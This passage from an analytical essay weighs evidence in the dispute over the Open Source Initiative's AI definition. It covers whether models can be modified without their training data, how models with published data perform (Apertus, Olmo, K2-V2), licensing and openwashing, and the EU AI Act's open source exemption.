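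The G7 rule fits the OSI's legal argument better than version 1.0 does, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. The OSI says the obstacle to sharing data is often uncertainty about the law rather than a clear prohibition. The ministers didn't say whether a credible fear of a lawsuit makes sharing "legally impossible", so a developer with a dataset like The Pile still wouldn't know whether a description was enough.

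## What the evidence says about the disagreement

Both sides make factual claims about what people can do to a model without its training data, how good a model can be if its developer publishes that data, and whether the OSAID discourages openwashing. Openwashing means presenting a product as open while withholding what openness normally requires. Evidence on all three questions has accumulated since version 1.0 of the OSAID, although hardly anyone collected it to settle this dispute.

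### Changing a model without its data

People routinely modify models without the original data. They need only the weights to fine-tune a released model for a particular language or field, quantise it (store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware) or distil it into a smaller model. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) counted almost two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student mentored by the OSI, analysed about 20,000 models on the site and reported in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that most were built on an existing model, most often one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

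In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues studied what such users want. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Software sorted the posts into topics, and the team picked the most discussed threads from the 23 relevant topics. One researcher then coded this sample, which the paper gives as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

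Some users, whom the researchers call purists, wanted the data and code so that anyone could rebuild a model. But other purists argued that a developer could withhold even the weights and publish only the code that runs them, a much looser standard than the OSAID. They reasoned from software licences, under which an open source program may come without its icons as long as users can supply their own. Pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone can afford to retrain one, and valued the weights far more.

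This supports the OSI's claim that practitioners don't necessarily use the data when they modify a model. But the forum's members had mostly chosen models that came without data, and the study recorded what they valued, not what different changes require. Members also repeated training when it was cheap enough. After one member shared a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and the method behind it, others donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights.

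Other changes are harder to make without the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), a review of earlier research, notes that a model's performance depends on the age, mix and filtering of the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and that some of these effects survive fine-tuning. Researchers who inspected training collections found that they contained test questions and that filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. Someone who has only the weights might notice that a model writes badly about a minority group, but couldn't trace the problem to a filter.

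Apertus, a family of language models from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, provides evidence for both sides. The team had all the data and code for version 1.0, but to make version 1.5 it continued training the finished weights instead of starting again, adding the ability to interpret images and sound (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). So even developers who have all the data and code may prefer to start from the weights.

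They still needed the data, though. They based the new training mix on the old one, but in their first attempt at the smaller model, the launch scripts left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The model got worse at handling text, and the team discarded the run. The missing text may not have been the only cause, because the team had also set the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) too high. An outsider who wanted to add images to a model with undisclosed data would have to guess which text to keep training it on.

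Apertus also shows why it is hard to remove material from a model. If a website's owner blocks crawlers this year, the team excludes copies of the site's pages collected in earlier years. But version 1.5 inherits weights from version 1.0, which may have been trained on those pages before the owner objected, and excluding them now does not undo that training. The surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without the pages, which requires the rest of the data.

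None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give two teams the same faulty model to repair and only one of them the training data. They do suggest that weights are enough for most of the changes people now make, and that the data matters most for finding and undoing what went wrong in the original training.

### How good models with published data are

Several developers now publish their training data along with the weights and code. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced the release of Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. Ai2 again published its full training data with Olmo 3, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The data includes a six-trillion-token collection called Dolma 3, as The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reported. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

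Xu and colleagues compared the larger Apertus model with other models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off for all of them. The figures are percentage scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Model | Weights | Data published? | Knowledge | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
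| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | Yes | 56.4 | 87.8 | 52.9 | 70.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | Yes | 66.0 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 86.9 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | Yes | 73.3 | 31.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | No | 71.1 | 90.2 | 59.9 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | No | 84.8 | 90.9 | 78.7 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | No | 81.9 | 88.0 | 74.9 | 96.2 |

LLM360's K2-V2 beat Llama 3.3 on knowledge and mathematics, but Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026, have fewer weights than the three models with published data but beat them on every test here.

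The gap is smaller among small models. AMD's Instella-MoE has 16 billion weights but uses only 2.8 billion of them for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 73.2 across tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming and conversation, compared with 70.5 for Google's Gemma-4-E4B and 69.7 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. AMD made these comparisons itself, and its model needs more memory than its number of active weights suggests. The smaller Apertus model beat Qwen3.5-9B at following instructions, 87.1 to 84.3, but was far behind it in mathematics, 41.2 to 71.4.

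Publishing data doesn't explain all of these gaps, because models with published data also differ greatly. With reasoning turned on, Olmo 3.1 got 78.8% on the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, while the larger Apertus model got 21.7%. The Apertus team had trained that model on only half the planned data, to save computing power for its next project. Money and training methods also matter, and the companies with the most money mostly keep their data private.

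People also don't need the best model for every purpose. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reported that Apertus had more than four million downloads in a year and some real-world uses, but was still weak on key tasks. The OSI feared that a full-data rule would leave open source AI in a tiny niche. This evidence suggests that the niche would contain useful models, but not the strongest downloadable ones.

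### Publishing data and having the right to license it

According to Xu and colleagues, anyone can download all the training datasets for Apertus. The Apertus team left out data marked as non-commercial or research-only, and data whose licence requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms. But most of the text came from web pages. Someone who compiles web pages can license the collection, but that licence doesn't include permission from everyone who wrote a page.

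The team relied instead on website owners to opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Excluding sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. Even that wouldn't have established permission, since a site can leave crawlers unblocked without licensing its pictures.

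Apertus would therefore satisfy a rule that developers must publish their data, but probably not Paul Barker's rule that all of it must carry an open licence. EleutherAI's Common Pile, which consists of public domain and openly licensed text, is a better test of whether developers can meet that rule. Its creators used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained with similar computing power. So Barker was wrong if he meant that no large language model could meet his rule. But those Llama models date from 2023 and are far less capable than Gemma 4.

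### Llama and the European Open Source AI Index

Meta called Llama 3.1 the next generation of its "open source large language model". Dingemanse (2024), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, found that Meta had released scripts for running the model but no training code, and that people had to fill in a consent form to get the weights. Meta described the training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and said none of it came from Meta's own products.

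Licensing is a separate problem. Toscano found that Qwen's licence restricts products with more than 100 million active users, and that Llama's has similar restrictions. Llama 4's licence also has a clause against use in the EU. Lee and colleagues cite critics, including the OSI, who object to Llama's limits on use and on competitors. Some r/LocalLLaMA users replied that they would never build anything big enough to reach Meta's commercial limits. A start-up that hoped to grow would still have to plan around them.

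The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of a 2023 project called Opening Up ChatGPT, rates models on 14 dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. Five cover the release of the code, and of the data and weights for both the base model and the version tuned to follow instructions. Six cover documentation, from comments on the code to peer-reviewed papers. The other three cover the licence and two ways of accessing the model. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness comes in degrees and has many parts, so the useful questions are how open a model is and in what respects.

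A model can do well on the index and still fail the OSAID. Dingemanse judged the open source claim of BloomZ, a model from the BigScience research project, "well-founded", largely because its makers had released and documented so much. But BloomZ fails the OSAID because the licence on its weights forbids some harmful uses, a restriction the index allows. Models lose marks on the index for missing data, which the OSAID allows if the developer describes the data well enough.

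In May 2025, Blankvoort and Jitsev (2025) assessed Teuken for the index. Teuken is a family of language models from OpenGPT-X, a project that received about 15 million euros from the German government and called its models open source. The project had published the weights but not the full training data, and the reviewers couldn't find the training code. They concluded that "open weights" was a better description.

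They also tried to identify the data Teuken was trained on from the published sources. One link led to an error page, and some sources required a University of Zurich account. A newer version had replaced an Irish collection, and the newspapers in a Norwegian collection had disappeared after the model's release. The project hadn't explained how it changed the balance of languages before training.

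Teuken also fails the OSAID, because the definition requires the training code and directions for obtaining public data. Teuken's developers could have prevented some of these problems with better documentation, but even a perfect list couldn't have kept the Norwegian newspapers online. That weakens the OSI's argument that a description can outlast the data, because the surviving description may no longer be enough to build an equivalent system.

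### Whether the definition restrains openwashing

Critics can use the OSAID as a fixed standard for judging companies' claims. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that openwashing is hard to identify while people disagree about what "open" means. Researchers also use the OSI's distinctions. Islam and Zaman, for example, relied on them to divide their models into two groups.

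There is less sign that companies have changed their behaviour. A year after version 1.0, Toscano searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and found that between 50% and 60% had no licence at all, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them. Custom licences with restrictions were becoming more popular. Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases on 24 points of disclosure about pretraining and made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family. The score fell in 11 comparisons and rose in six. Many of these releases came before the OSAID, so we can't blame it for the decline, but the figures show no general move towards disclosure.

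The fear that the definition would help openwashers has little support either. To meet it, they would have to publish their complete training code, which none of the 27 open-weight releases in the same audit did. Companies that call such models open source do so despite the OSAID's requirements.

### What the EU exemption requires

Companies may have more reason to care about the EU's AI Act than about the OSI. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Even exempt developers must have a policy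 for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts use above a certain number of users. That rules out licences like Llama's. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that neither the EU nor the OSI recognises Llama 2 as open source.

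But the exemption requires neither the training data nor the training code. A company that releases its weights under a standard open source licence can qualify even if it falls well short of the OSAID. Geuter thought legislators might use the OSI's definition, but they wrote their own, weaker test for this exemption. A company that wants lighter duties in the EU therefore gains nothing extra by meeting the OSAID, and a stricter OSAID wouldn't by itself change what the EU requires.

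### Four models under two rules

The table compares the OSAID with a full-data rule, which keeps the OSAID's other requirements but makes developers publish all their training data. The hospital model is hypothetical.

| Model | What the developer releases | OSAID | Full-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Weights under a restrictive licence; no training code; a vague account of the data | Fails | Fails |
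| DeepSeek R1 | Weights under the MIT licence; an account of the training methods; no data | Fails | Fails |
| Olmo 3 | Weights, code, checkpoints and all the training data | Very likely passes | Very likely passes |
| Hospital model | Freely licensed weights, all the code and a complete description of private scans | Passes | Fails |

Llama would fail the OSAID even if Meta published all its data, because of the licence. R1's licence doesn't have that problem, but as Smith and colleagues note, DeepSeek didn't disclose the training data. To meet the OSAID, DeepSeek would have to describe the data fully and release all the code. Olmo 3 has no official verdict, but an earlier OLMo passed the OSI's trial review. Apertus would be a harder case, because people must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading it, which may conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

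The two rules give the same answer for all three real models. Islam and Zaman's audit suggests that this is common. The best-documented open-weight release met 10 of their 24 criteria, while the worst-documented release in the more open group met 14. A developer that published all its code and a thorough description, but not the data, would probably have scored between 10 and 14, and no release did. The gap partly reflects how the researchers formed the groups. They also left out specialised models, for which the OSI expects developers to have good reasons to withhold data.

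The disagreement about the hospital matters more in principle than it yet does for general-purpose language models. Suppose a second hospital wants the tumour model to work with a new type of scanner. Both rules allow it to train the weights further on its own scans. But the model may then get worse at reading images from the old scanners, as Apertus got worse at text. The first hospital can mix the original scans back in to prevent this, but the second can't.
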